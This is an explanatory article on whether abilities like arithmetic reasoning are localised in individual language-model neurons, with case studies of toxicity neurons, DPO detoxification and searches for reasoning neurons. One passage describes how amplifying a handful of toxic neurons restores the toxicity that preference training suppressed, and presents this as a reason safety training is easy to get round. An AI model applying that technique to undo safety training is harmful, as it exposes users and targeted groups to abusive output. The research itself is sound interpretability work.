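# Are abstract abilities such as arithmetic reasoning located in individual neurons of a language model, or spread across many?

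## What would it mean for an ability to sit in a few neurons?

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. Mechanistic interpretability research tries to explain those predictions from the network's internal parts, often by locating the parts responsible for a particular behaviour. Researchers have found single neurons that push a model towards toxic words. An ability such as arithmetic might also depend on a few neurons, or it might be spread across thousands. Engineers could monitor, repair or switch off an ability that depended on a few neurons far more easily than one spread across the whole network.

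"Neuron" has an exact meaning in language models but "sit in" does not, so two research groups can reach opposite answers about the same model by using different tests.

### Inside the model

A model first splits its text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. In the smallest version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model that researchers still use for experiments, the list has 768 entries. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers (12 in that model), each with two kinds of component. Attention heads move information between token positions, so the vector for "it" can take in information from an earlier noun. The feed-forward network, or MLP, works on each position separately. Each component reads the vector, computes something and adds the result back instead of replacing the vector. Researchers call this running vector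 the residual stream. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) describes it as a shared channel, where any component can influence any later one because their outputs are added together.

After the last layer, the model compares the final vector with a stored vector for every token in its vocabulary. The comparison gives each token a score, called a logit, and a higher logit means a higher probability.

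The neurons are inside the feed-forward layer. Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, wrote the layer's output in a form that makes them easy to see:

FFN(x) = m₁v₁ + m₂v₂ + … + mₙvₙ, where mᵢ = f(x · kᵢ)

Here x is the vector that enters the layer. Neuron i has two vectors, kᵢ and its value vector vᵢ, which stay fixed after training. The product x · kᵢ measures how well the input matches kᵢ, and the function f turns that match into an activation mᵢ. The neuron then adds mᵢvᵢ to the residual stream. Since only mᵢ changes from one input to the next, the neuron can only add a larger or smaller amount of the same vector.

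Recent models such as Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral use a gated version with two reading vectors, mᵢ = f(x · gᵢ) × (x · uᵢ). *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) describes this version for one model from each family. When the second factor is negative, the neuron may subtract its value vector instead of adding it.

The small GPT-2 has about 37,000 neurons, with 3,072 in each of its 12 layers. The models that Li and Subramani studied, with two to four billion parameters, have between 229,376 and 350,208 neurons, but only 234 to 1,188 attention heads and feed-forward layers.

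### Reading a neuron and interfering with it

The easiest way to find out what a neuron does is vocabulary projection, which compares the neuron's value vector with every token's stored vector, using the same comparison the model makes at the end, and lists the tokens that score highest. Suppose that vectors have two entries and the vocabulary has four tokens: "coffee" (2, 1), "tea" (2, 0), "seven" (−1, 2) and "which" (−2, 1). A neuron with value vector (1, 0.5) gives "coffee" a score of 2.5, "tea" 2, "seven" 0 and "which" −1.5. Anyone reading that list would label it a hot-drinks neuron. At an activation of 2, it raises the logit of "coffee" by 5 and lowers that of "which" by 3. At an activation of −1, the signs flip, so the neuron lowers the logits of "coffee" and "tea" and raises that of "which".

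Real lists look much like this. Geva and colleagues found a GPT-2 neuron that promotes "drinks", "coffee", "tea", "soda" and "burgers". To check that they weren't seeing patterns in noise, they had graduate students inspect the top 30 tokens of 120 GPT-2 value vectors and look for any pattern that at least four tokens shared. The students tied 37% of the tokens to a concept, compared with 16% for random vectors with the same average and spread. So the structure is real, although people also find patterns in noise, and most tokens on the real lists fitted no concept. Geva and colleagues also note that several value vectors together may produce a meaning that none of them has alone, which someone reading one neuron at a time would miss.

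A legible list of words also does not show that the model relies on the neuron. Ahmad and colleagues searched four models for neurons and similar units whose lists contained words for truth or falsity, then measured how much each contributed when the model judged a statement true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for the judgment. Many other units with equally clear lists contributed nothing or pushed the model towards the wrong answer.

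To build a probe, researchers record a model's internal state on many inputs and train a simple classifier or regression to predict some property from it, such as the last digit of a sum. If the probe succeeds on new inputs, the state contains the information, but later layers may not use it. For this reason, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, place a successful probe near the bottom of a six-level scale of claims about a feature (the field's term for a property that a network represents). They place evidence that an intervention changes behaviour at the fifth level. A failed probe is also only weak evidence that the information is absent. They give the example of a network that stores two features, each either 0 or 1, as their difference in a single number. If the two are rarely both 1, a decoder that treats positive and negative values separately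 recovers both almost perfectly, while the best linear probe never explains more than half the variance of either.

Showing that a component causes a behavior requires an intervention. In an ablation, researchers remove a component's contribution by setting it to zero, replacing it with its average over a dataset, or adding a lot of noise, and then see what changes. Activation patching is more selective. In an example from Heimersheim and Nanda's *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024), researchers run the model on "The Louvre is in" and save its activations. They then run it on "The Colosseum is in", but replace one component's activation with the saved one. They measure how far the answer moves from Rome towards Paris, and repeat this for every component of interest. Both prompts are in English and ask for a location, so the swap leaves those features unchanged and traces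 only the landmark's identity.

Copying activations from a corrupted prompt into a normal run shows which components the model needs to keep its answer. Copying them in the other direction shows which components are enough to restore the answer, but these may not be the whole mechanism. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" using an attention head, which carries "Nobel" forward, and a later neuron, which combines the two words. Restoring the neuron alone would bring back the answer, because its saved activation already reflects the head's output. The experiment would identify the neuron as a bottleneck but miss the attention head.

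Even plain zero ablation, which sets a neuron's activation to zero, is less neutral than it looks. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 3 on a true statement and 1 on the matching false one. The midpoint, 2, carries no information about truth. Zero is twice as far below that midpoint as 1 is, so zeroing the neuron sends a signal for "false" twice as strong as a false statement would. Ahmad and colleagues make the general point that every ablation changes the activation by some amount, and in the usual methods the data determine that amount, not the experimenter.

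### Four tests

With these tools one can say what "localised" means. An ability is localised if a small set of units passes four tests:

- Necessity: removing the set breaks the ability, and does so more than removing equally many random units.
- Sufficiency: keeping only the set, and ablating the other units, preserves the ability.
- Specificity: other abilities survive the removal.
- Reproducibility: a new search on fresh data finds the same set.

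An ability is distributed if many units carry it jointly and no small set of units meets all four criteria. Li and Subramani propose nearly the same criteria, but replace reproducibility with consistency, meaning that the same units recur across examples of a task.

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) measure the necessity and sufficiency of circuits, small parts of a model that reproduce its behaviour on a task when the rest is ablated. Suppose the right answer's logit exceeds the wrong answer's by 4 in the full model, by 0 with every candidate unit ablated, and by 3.6 with only the circuit intact. The circuit then scores 3.6/4, or 0.9, on sufficiency. To measure necessity, the circuit is ablated instead. If the gap is then 0.4, the rest of the model scores 0.1. With a perfect circuit, the circuit would score 1 and the rest of the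 model 0. On subject-verb agreement, where the model must continue "The parents" with "are" and not "is", about 200 neurons of Llama 3.1 8B came close to perfect on both measures.

So a small set can pass two of the tests for a grammatical habit, but the other two are harder to pass together. Li and Subramani took six tasks, including addition, and for each of 1,000 examples per task selected the 10% of units with the highest estimated importance. When the units were attention heads and whole feed-forward layers, those that recurred in at least half the examples made up 88.6% of a typical example's set. But they were hardly specific to the task, since ablating a task's own set lowered its accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating another task's set. When the units were single neurons, ablating a task's own set lowered accuracy far more than ablating another task's, but the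 recurring neurons made up only 3.9% of a typical example's set. Consistency of this kind is a stricter test than reproducibility, because two large samples can give the same average set even when single examples differ. Still, two standard methods for estimating importance, applied to the same task and model, gave neuron sets that shared only 16% of their combined members.

That last measure, shared members divided by all members, is the Jaccard index, which Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) used to test reproducibility in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*. They drew 100 resampled datasets from the same source, repeated the whole search on each, and found that small changes in the data or the settings produced very different circuits. Some of this variation comes from the search method. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) reports a method whose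 circuits agree better across samples and explain the model's behaviour about as well. Some of the variation also seems to come from the models, which may handle what a researcher regards as one task as several. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) compared 136 pairs of variants of the same task and found only 43 pairs in which each variant's circuit also worked on the other.

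None of the tests has a natural pass mark, so localisation comes in degrees. The true-or-false verdict is at the more localised end. In Llama 3 8B, Ahmad and colleagues swapped one neuron's activation for its value on the opposite statement, and the model's preference for the right verdict fell by 52.7%. Negation is more spread out. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) scored 353,280 neurons for their part in changing a model's answer when a prompt contains a "not". The top 1% accounted for 39.7% of the positive score and the top 10% for 75.5%. That is a strong concentration, but the top 1% is still 3,533 neurons, and more than half of the positive score comes from neurons outside that group.

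### Redundancy and cancellation

Two toy cases show how a careful experimenter can still get the wrong answer.

In the first example, three neurons each add 0.6 to a score, and the model answers correctly if the score exceeds 1. The total is 1.8. Ablating any one neuron leaves 1.2, so the answer is still right and no neuron seems to matter. Ablating two leaves 0.6, and the answer is wrong. Patching one neuron at a time into a corrupted run also fails to show that any neuron matters, because it raises the score from 0 to only 0.6. This redundancy also shows why reproducibility belongs among the tests. Any two of the three neurons pass both necessity and sufficiency, so one search may return the first and second and another the second and third. Each result will look like a complete success, although the two sets have a Jaccard index of one third.

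Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, compares the situation to a puzzle from philosophy. Two children throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment. If either one had not thrown, the bottle would have broken anyway, so by the usual test ("would it have happened without this?") neither rock broke it. He expects methods that ablate one component at a time to systematically overlook redundant causes, but notes that the effects of components in real networks mostly add up, so ablating one usually has some visible effect. Ablating any one of the toy neurons, for example, removes a third of the score, which checking only whether the answer is right would miss. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend logit differences over accuracy for this reason. The problem still remains, though. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) describes an exhaustive search of small networks that found several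 different circuits that each reproduced the network's behaviour without error.

In the second case, one neuron adds 5 to the score, another subtracts 4.9, and the rest of the model adds 1.5, for a total of 1.6. The answer is right if the total falls between 1 and 2. Removing only the first neuron gives −3.4 and removing only the second gives 6.5, both far outside that range. Removing both gives 1.5, which is still right. Because of this cancellation, removing neurons one at a time overstates how much the answer depends on each one.

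Something like both effects occurs in real models. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reported that when researchers ablate an attention layer, later components make up part of the loss. Heimersheim and Nanda put the compensation at about 70%, which would make an important component look less than a third as important as it is. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found the same behaviour across model sizes and families, though the repair was imperfect. Ahmad and colleagues argue that the cause is cancellation, rather than the more natural explanation of redundancy, in which spare parts switch on when the main part fails. When they reduced the main neurons' signal step by step in a true-or-false task, the contribution of most other units changed linearly, with no sign of a switch. Of 68 units that responded reliably, 52 already opposed the main signal in the untouched model, and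 they had less to oppose once it weakened. This evidence comes from one task with a one-word answer, plus a check on a well-known circuit in GPT-2, so it may not cover every case of self-repair. But it means that a drop in performance after an ablation reflects both the neuron's own contribution and the changes in everything that depends on it.

### What "distributed" can mean

An ability can be spread across many neurons in a single layer, each contributing a little, or across many layers, with few neurons in each. Arora and colleagues found an example of the second kind when they prompted Llama 3.1 8B for the capital of the state containing Dallas. They identified 23 neurons with clear roles in getting from Dallas to Texas to Austin, and those neurons ranged from the first layer to the last.

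The least intuitive possibility is that an ability lies along a direction, meaning a particular combination of many neurons' activations. Suppose a model uses two neurons to mark French text with the activations (1, 1) and the presence of a number with (1, −1). Both neurons respond to both properties, so neither represents French alone. But the sum of the two activations is 2 for French text and 0 for a number, and the difference is 0 for French text and 2 for a number, so both properties can be recovered. Each property is localised to a single direction, but ablating one neuron at a time would make it look distributed.

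Neurons that respond to several unrelated things are common, and *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) calls them polysemantic. The leading explanation is superposition, in which a model represents more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) explored this in small networks. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) points out that when features outnumber neurons, they cannot each have their own neuron, so some neurons must help represent several features.

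Shi and colleagues work through the smallest interesting case, three features in a two-dimensional space, with their directions 120 degrees apart. If only the first feature is present, with strength 1, reading along the three directions gives 1, −½ and −½. A unit that sets negative values to zero, as many neurons do, turns these into 1, 0 and 0, which are the correct strengths. If all three features are equally present, the directions sum to zero, so the state is the same as if none were present. Superposition therefore works well for features that seldom occur together and poorly for features that often do. The review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) suggests picturing such a model as a compressed copy of a much larger network in which every concept has its own neuron. Sparse autoencoders are an attempt to recover something like that larger network.

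The French example shows that a polysemantic neuron does not prove superposition, since the example's two directions do not overlap. The amount of superposition can also vary within a model. According to the survey *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* (2024), experiments on language models found many features sharing neurons in the early layers and some high-level features with dedicated neurons in the middle layers. Where features share neurons, single-neuron ablation is a weaker test of both specificity and necessity, two of the four tests. Removing a neuron damages every feature that uses it, and each of those features may survive the loss because it also uses other neurons.

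### Calculation and arithmetic reasoning

The word "arithmetic" covers two abilities. Calculation is working out the result of one stated operation, such as 18 + 4. Arithmetic reasoning is solving a word problem by choosing, ordering and carrying out several calculations. For example, if a grocer has 18 apples, receives 4 more and packs them all in bags of 2, finding the number of bags requires recognizing that the problem calls for addition and then division, and calculating 18 + 4 = 22 and 22 ÷ 2 = 11.

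A model can fail at choosing the right calculation or at carrying it out. It may set up 18 + 4 correctly and write 23, or it may correctly multiply 18 by 4 when the problem calls for addition. The result of a short sum is only a token or two, but for a word problem, models usually write out their intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Each written result becomes input for the next step, so some of the state of the computation is in the text, outside any neuron.

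Arithmetic reasoning depends on calculation, but not the reverse. Any neurons that a model needs for adding will therefore also look necessary for word problems, since one wrong sum makes the later steps wrong. The same is true of neurons that it needs for reading the question. So a lower score on word problems after an ablation does not show that the ablated neurons are where arithmetic reasoning is located. The experimenter also has to check whether the damaged model can still do the bare sums, and whether it chose the right operations in the right order in the word problems it got wrong.

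## How were toxicity neurons found, and how much do they explain?

Several teams have searched language models for the neurons behind toxic language, which makes toxicity a good first case for the four tests. In this research, "toxic" covers insults, threats, profanity, sexual remarks and attacks on people's identity. Most of the experiments use the "challenge" part of RealToxicityPrompts, a set of about 1,200 sentence openings that models tend to continue in very toxic ways. The model continues each opening for 10 or 20 tokens, and an automatic scorer rates the result from 0 (harmless) to 1 (toxic).

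### Ten neurons for polite words

Geva and colleagues cut GPT-2's toxicity almost in half by changing ten neurons that promote polite and cautious words rather than toxic ones. They had found that feed-forward layers select a token mainly by raising its score, and seldom by lowering the scores of other tokens. They therefore expected that promoting competing words would reduce toxic language.

The researchers used a version of GPT-2 with 98,304 neurons in 24 layers. They searched the 30 tokens that each neuron's value vector promotes most for words such as "safe" and "peace", which took less than five minutes, and chose ten neurons. One promotes "thank", "thanks" and "apologies", another promotes "peaceful", "stable" and "calm", and a third promotes "should", "MUST" and "ought". The researchers then fixed the activations of all ten at 3, a high value, whatever the input.

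The share of continuations that the scorer called toxic fell from 58.5% to 30.8%, and the share containing threats fell from 16.4% to 6.0%. The model also became somewhat worse at predicting real writing, with its perplexity rising from 21.7 to 25.3. The choice of neurons mattered a great deal, since the toxic share fell only to 52.7% when the team instead used ten drawn at random from those whose top tokens the scorer rated as harmless.

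The experiment shows that a constant push towards polite words makes toxic words less likely. It doesn't show which neurons produce toxic words without that push.

### From a probe to toxic neurons

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, looked for toxicity neurons in GPT-2 Medium, which also has 24 layers and 98,304 neurons. They first trained a probe to predict whether a comment was toxic from its last-layer residual stream, averaged over all tokens. The comments came from Jigsaw, a public dataset of 561,808 comments labeled toxic or non-toxic. The probe classified 94% of held-out comments correctly.

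The probe's weights form a vector with as many entries as a value vector, so the directions of the two can be compared. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular vectors and −1 for opposite ones. Lee and colleagues ranked all the value vectors by their cosine similarity to the probe and kept the top 128.

Vocabulary projection then provided a check, since the probe had learned from whole comments rather than lists of tokens. Many of the resulting token lists consisted of swear words. Others were more specialised. A neuron in layer 12 promotes "delusional", "hypocritical" and "arrogant", and one in layer 16 promotes "disgrace", "shameful" and "coward". Some promote sexual terms. The neurons seem to cover different kinds of toxicity, or different settings in which toxic text appeared in GPT-2's training data.

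To test whether these vectors affect what the model writes, the team subtracted a multiple of one of them from the last layer's residual stream during generation. Subtracting the vector of neuron 770 in layer 19 lowered the average toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.305. GPT-2 now continued "You are such a piece of" with "work" instead of an obscenity. Subtracting the probe's own vector lowered the score further, to 0.245.

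This is a striking result for a single vector, but subtracting the vector can remove more than the neuron contributed, unlike an ablation. Suppose a neuron adds 2 units of its value vector on some input and the experimenter subtracts 20. The first 2 units cancel the neuron's contribution. The other 18 cancel what other neurons and attention heads wrote in the same direction, or push the state past zero in that direction. The test therefore shows that the direction matters for toxic output, but not that the model depends on neuron 770.

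### Preference training leaves the neurons in place

Lee and colleagues mainly wanted to know what happens to these neurons when developers train a model to be less toxic. They used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which shows the model pairs of continuations of the same prompt and raises the probability of the preferred one relative to the other, while keeping the model close to its original state. They built 24,576 pairs from Wikipedia sentences. In each pair, the preferred continuation was GPT-2's ordinary output, and the other was toxic text made by steering GPT-2 with the probe. After training, the toxicity score was 0.208.

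The toxic value vectors had hardly changed, and every set of weights in the trained model had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original. But the toxic neurons activated less, because many tiny changes in earlier layers had shifted the residual stream so that it no longer matched the vectors these neurons use to read their input.

If that account is right, making those neurons easier to activate should bring the toxicity back. Lee and colleagues took the seven neurons closest to the probe, out of 98,304 in the model, and multiplied their reading vectors by ten. The toxicity score rose from 0.208 to 0.458, about the level of the original GPT-2, and perplexity stayed the same. They concluded that DPO bypasses the toxic neurons without removing them, and they offer this as one reason users can get round safety training so easily.

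### How much of the effect runs through toxic neurons

If DPO works by reducing the activations of a few toxic neurons, as that study seems to suggest, then reducing them by hand by the same amount should give most of DPO's benefit. Yang, Sondej and colleagues, including Lee, tested this on GPT-2 Medium and three newer models in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2025).

They trained each model with DPO on Lee's pairs, then recorded every neuron's average activation over 1,199 prompts and 20 generated tokens per prompt. They patched those averages into the original, pre-DPO model only for the toxic neurons, which they defined as the 256 closest to that model's probe.

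In Llama 3.1 8B, the original model had a toxicity score of 0.496 and the DPO model 0.241, a drop of 0.255. Patching the 256 toxic neurons lowered the score by 0.008, to 0.488, so these neurons account for about 3% of DPO's effect. The share was 2.5% in Gemma 2 2B and 16.5% in Mistral 7B. It was highest, at 23.9%, in GPT-2 Medium, the model Lee originally studied. When Yang and colleagues counted only neurons with a toxic word among their top ten tokens, Llama had seven, which accounted for 2% of the effect.

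The rest of the effect comes from neurons that nobody would pick out by reading their word lists. A negative activation reverses what a neuron writes, and in the three newer models about half of all neurons have negative activations on average. Such a neuron writes a little toxicity if its value vector points away from toxicity. Flipping the sign of one such vector in Llama turns its top tokens into a list of swear words. Yang and colleagues sorted the neurons that helped to reduce toxicity into four groups:

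- Toxic vector, positive activation: the activation falls, so the neuron writes less toxicity.
- Toxic vector, negative activation: the activation becomes more negative, so the neuron pushes harder away from toxicity.
- Anti-toxic vector, positive activation: the activation rises, with the same result.
- Anti-toxic vector, negative activation: the activation moves up towards zero, so the neuron writes less toxicity.

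In Llama, the groups are about equal in size and together contain 239,460 neurons, about half of the model's total. Patching all of them lowered the score to 0.278, which is 85% of the way to the DPO model's score. The table gives the scores for all four models. The GPT-2 figures differ from Lee's because Yang and colleagues scored toxicity with Detoxify, while Lee and colleagues used Perspective.

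| Model | Original | 256 toxic neurons patched | All four groups patched | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.545 | 0.465 | 0.139 | 0.210 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.488 | 0.482 | 0.260 | 0.245 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.507 | 0.455 | 0.138 | 0.191 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.496 | 0.488 | 0.278 | 0.241 |

Only the group with toxic vectors and positive activations matches the everyday idea of a toxicity neuron. In Llama, this group contains about 61,000 neurons. Patching all of them gave a score of 0.488, the same as patching only the 256 closest to the probe, so searching for more neurons of this kind would not have closed the gap.

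The drop in toxicity from patching the four groups is less surprising because Yang and colleagues chose neurons that had moved away from the toxic direction during training. The other neurons, a little under half, moved towards it, and patching only those raised GPT-2's toxicity score from 0.545 to 0.853. The four groups can beat DPO in two of the models because patching them leaves out the changes that increased toxicity. The useful finding is how many neurons are needed to reproduce the effect.

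The share also depends on the method. *Ablation is Not Enough to Emulate DPO*, an earlier version of the work, attributed 31.8% of the reduction in toxicity to toxic neurons after ablating them. Another version, *Toxic Neurons Aren't Enough to Explain DPO*, reported 4.9% by adding up the neurons' projections onto the probe. All of these figures put the toxic neurons' share below half, but quoting one without its method would be misleading.

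Yang and colleagues then tried to get the same result without any training. They took the 55% of neurons in each group whose vectors were most relevant to the probe's direction, and raised or lowered each activation by 1%, whichever reduced toxicity. Llama's score fell to 0.241, the same as the DPO model's. One drawback was that its continuations of Wikipedia sentences overlapped somewhat less with the real text than the DPO model's did (0.196 against 0.221). These tiny changes worked because about a quarter of a million neurons changed together along one direction. In the terms of the previous section, toxicity here is distributed over neurons but fairly well localised to a direction.

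### Removing toxic neurons

Yang's percentages describe how DPO works, not how much of a model's toxicity the toxic neurons cause. Measuring that requires ablating the neurons themselves. Duan, Yin and colleagues (2026) did this in *Projecting Out the Malice*, using GPT-2 Medium and Qwen3 0.6B, a small model from Alibaba. They set the activations of the 500 most toxic neurons to zero, nearly four times as many as Lee had collected. The toxicity score fell by only 0.08 in GPT-2 and 0.04 in Qwen3, which is little evidence that these neurons are necessary for toxicity.

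Duan's explanation is that other neurons can rebuild the missing direction. Suppose the toxic direction is (1, 1), and one neuron has exactly that value vector. Two others have the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), and neither one's top tokens look toxic. If both are active, their sum is (1, 1), so the model can still produce the toxic direction after the obvious neuron is ablated. Negative activations can also help restore it, since Duan and colleagues found harmless-looking neurons in Qwen3 that promote swear words when their activation is negative. The small drop fits this explanation but does not establish it, because later layers may also have made up for part of the loss.

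They instead removed a subspace, which is every combination of a few chosen directions. At each layer, they compared the feed-forward output on toxic and harmless versions of 500 sentences and extracted the directions that differed most. They kept the directions whose top tokens overlapped most with a list of bad words, merged them into one small subspace, and edited the weights so that no feed-forward layer could write into it. In Llama 3.1 8B, this lowered the toxicity score from 0.427 to 0.245 and raised perplexity from 9.71 to 11.16. Removing a random subspace of the same size lowered the toxicity score only to 0.413, so most of the drop depended on which directions were removed.

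Whether a model has one toxic direction or several is less clear. *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) reports that probes for many layers of Llama 3.1 8B found moderately similar toxic directions in neighbouring layers. Most pairs of layers, however, had a cosine similarity below 0.5, so one direction could not describe the whole model. Duan and colleagues also found several distinct directions, although adding a direction from a middle layer made the top tokens toxic in early and late layers too. Using several directions makes a neuron's role harder to state. When Yang and colleagues replaced their probe in GPT-2 with three directions, for strong swearing, milder insults and sexual terms, about 75% of the value vectors pointed towards toxicity on at least one direction and away from it on another. Most neurons then had no overall toxic or anti-toxic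 label, so the team went back to a single probe.

*Redefining Experts* (Shaik, Mazhar and colleagues, 2025) compared single neurons with larger units as detectors of toxic text. Its main measure was the chance that a detector scores a toxic text higher than a harmless one, which is 50% for guessing. On English comments, the neuron-based detectors averaged 54.7% and those based on whole layers averaged 63.3%. In Llama 3.1, only about 7% of neurons exceeded 55%. A few neurons can still be good detectors despite the low average, but a search that accepts any neuron above 50%, as some earlier work did, will collect a lot of noise.

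They also object that such searches mix up two roles. One neuron may respond to abuse in the text that the model reads, while another may help to write abuse. Selecting neurons by their response and switching them off can damage the model's ability to recognise toxicity, along with much else. In Llama 2, setting the selected neurons to zero removed all toxic output, but it did so by making the model write gibberish, and perplexity rose from 6.23 to more than 43,000. Tests therefore need to measure specificity, meaning whether other abilities stay intact, as well as toxicity.

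Shaik and colleagues therefore edited the last matrix in the model, which holds the stored token vectors, instead of the neurons. They split the matrix into independent directions (its singular vectors), measured which were more active just before the model wrote a toxic token, and weakened those. Toxic continuations in Llama 2 fell from 11.1% to 4.7%, and perplexity rose to 9.84. In GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2, the same method reduced toxic continuations only from 8.8% to 8.0%.

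One of the paper's examples is a news-style sentence about an alleged sexual crime. The edited model reports the same crime using a milder word. This counts as a success under the paper's method, although neither sentence insults anybody. The edit acts at the point where the model selects words, so it changes the wording, and the scorer rates the milder wording as less toxic.

### Why the search was easy

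Toxicity suits this kind of search because much of it shows in single tokens. Yang and colleagues found that ten words could nearly replace the probe, which had been trained on half a million labelled comments. They averaged the stored vectors of five swear words and insults, subtracted the average for "hello", "thanks", "friend", "peace" and "welcome", and used the difference as the toxic direction. Using this direction to change 60% of the neurons lowered Llama's toxicity score to 0.258, close to DPO's 0.241.

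The Jigsaw comments were available to anyone, so Lee, Yang and Duan could all train probes on them without annotators of their own. Scoring a model's output can also be automated. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025) describes a typical setup, in which a model writes a reply of up to 64 tokens and a scorer marks it as toxic if it rates 0.5 or more. The activations behind that reply then become a training example for a probe. Because no person has to read the replies, a team can try hundreds of interventions and see at once which ones work. Labelled data and automatic scoring are not available in so simple a form for reasoning.

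These conveniences also limit what the experiments can find. Researchers choose neurons using swear words, or comments in which swear words are common, and then measure success with scorers trained on similar material. *IF-GUIDE* (2025) points out that Detoxify, which scored Yang's and Duan's results, was trained mostly on explicit toxicity. An intervention that removed only the swearing could therefore appear to have removed toxicity in general.

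### Insults without bad words

A comparison in Geva's paper suggests that much toxicity doesn't depend on specific offensive words. When the team stopped GPT-2 from writing any word on a banned list, the share of toxic continuations fell only from 58.5% to 46.9%, and the share with threats barely changed, from 16.4% to 16.3%. Some of the remaining toxicity may come from offensive words missing from the list. But a threat needs no special vocabulary, and the ten polite neurons cut threats by 63%, so they must have changed more than the choice of swear words.

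*MDIT-Bench* (2025) defines implicit toxicity as toxicity that does not rely on offensive language and may even sound positive, because it works through euphemism, metaphor or what the reader knows about the world. *HatePrototypes* (2025) uses collections of social media posts that express contempt for a group through sarcasm and insinuation. Calling somebody "surprisingly articulate" for a member of some group would be an example of implicit toxicity. Each word is harmless, so a list of top tokens would not reveal the insult.

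Automatic scorers have trouble with such text too. *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* (2026) reviews evidence that standard classifiers do worse on implicit hate than on explicit hate. In one study it covers, researchers rewarded a model for writing harmful text that classifiers would label harmless, and it learned many ways to do so. *IF-GUIDE* used a scorer trained for implicit toxicity and found that its untreated model had a toxicity rate of 0.563 over all prompts and 0.351 on nontoxic prompts. The method cut the overall rate by a factor of 2.4, so implicit toxicity can be reduced. But it did this by finding toxic signals in the training data, without needing to locate anything inside the model.

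Attempts to find implicit toxicity inside a model have had mixed results. Two of them used ToxiGen, a set of 274,000 toxic and harmless statements about minority groups, many of them without slurs. *From Directions to Cones* (2025) reports using these statements to search for a single toxic direction. Ablating one candidate made the model's output unintelligible. Ablating another stopped the model's outright refusals, but it still wrote nothing toxic. The second candidate may have been related more to refusal than to toxicity, and one failed search in a model with safety training is weak evidence that no toxic direction exists.

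*When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) gives some reason to think that models encode information about toxicity. It describes probes that use the activations of individual attention heads to predict whether people judged a ToxiGen statement to be toxic. The probes were about one percentage point more accurate on average in a model whose training data had included toxic text, and the heads with the best probes were candidates for steering. But this evidence comes only from probes, and it concerns attention heads, not neurons.

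There is no result yet for implicit toxicity comparable to Lee's 128 neurons or Yang's patching test. A researcher needs only an afternoon to find neurons that promote toxic words, and amplifying seven of them is enough to bring back the swearing that DPO had suppressed. But these neurons account for only part of toxic behaviour. Explicit toxicity largely survives the removal of 500 of them, and nobody has shown that veiled insults depend on them at all.

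## Why is arithmetic reasoning harder to search for than toxicity?

Rai and Yao (2024), in *An Investigation of Neuron Activation as a Unified Lens*, searched for reasoning neurons in Meta's Llama 2 7B by extending the method that Geva and colleagues had used to find neurons for polite words. They expected this search to be harder because a few keywords are often enough to judge whether a sentence is toxic, whereas reasoning is more abstract and combines several things, including logic and calculation. They therefore split reasoning into parts that do have keywords.

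### Neurons for "plus" and "therefore"

Rai and Yao chose seven concepts: logical connectors, addition, subtraction, multiplication, division, equality and calculation in general. They gave each concept a short list of seed tokens. The list for subtraction was "subtract", "minus", "sub" and the minus sign. The list for logical connectors included "first", "so", "then" and "therefore". The search had three steps:

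- Collecting active neurons: Llama 2 attempted 20 problems from GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems that need about two to eight steps each. At every token that the model generated, the researchers saved the neurons with the largest activations in each layer.
- Filtering by words: they used vocabulary projection to list the 20 tokens that each saved neuron promotes most, and kept the neuron only if at least two of them were seed tokens for the same concept.
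- Asking GPT-4: they showed the 20 tokens to GPT-4, an OpenAI model, and asked whether the neuron promoted the concept. This took about 1,300 queries.

The search found 113 of the model's about 350,000 neurons. The paper's breakdown adds up to 112: 65 for logical connectors, 18 for addition, 14 for calculation, 6 for equality, 5 for multiplication, and 2 each for subtraction and division. One addition neuron, in layer 21, promotes "+", "plus" and "and", along with Chinese and Japanese words for "and". Another, in layer 27, promotes both "plus" and "minus".

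Rai and Yao checked GPT-4's labels by hand and found no problems, but a fitting list of words does not show that the model relies on the neuron.

The connector neurons, more than half of the total, might help the model decide what to do next, or they might help it follow the format of its prompt. Rai and Yao's standard prompt gives the model eight worked examples to imitate, and most lines in them start with "First", "Then" or "So". A model that copies this format has to write those words whether or not it is reasoning well. In an example that the researchers plotted token by token, the connector neurons were most active at the beginnings of sentences, which we would expect in either case.

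### Adding noise

To test whether the model depends on these neurons, Rai and Yao added random noise to the neurons' value vectors and ran the model on the GSM8K test set. Accuracy fell from 16.83% to 4.54%. When they added noise to the same number of randomly chosen neurons, it fell only to 11.37%.

This is some evidence that the reasoning neurons are necessary, but the comparison is uneven because more active neurons add more noise. Adding noise ε to a neuron's value vector v changes its output from mv to m(v + ε), or mv + mε, where m is its activation. On the standard prompt, the reasoning neurons had an average activation of 2.51, compared with 1.15 for random neurons, so the same noise would reach the residual stream about 2.2 times as strongly through the reasoning neurons. Rai and Yao matched the two groups by number of neurons, not by activation, so some of the extra damage may be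 unrelated to reasoning.

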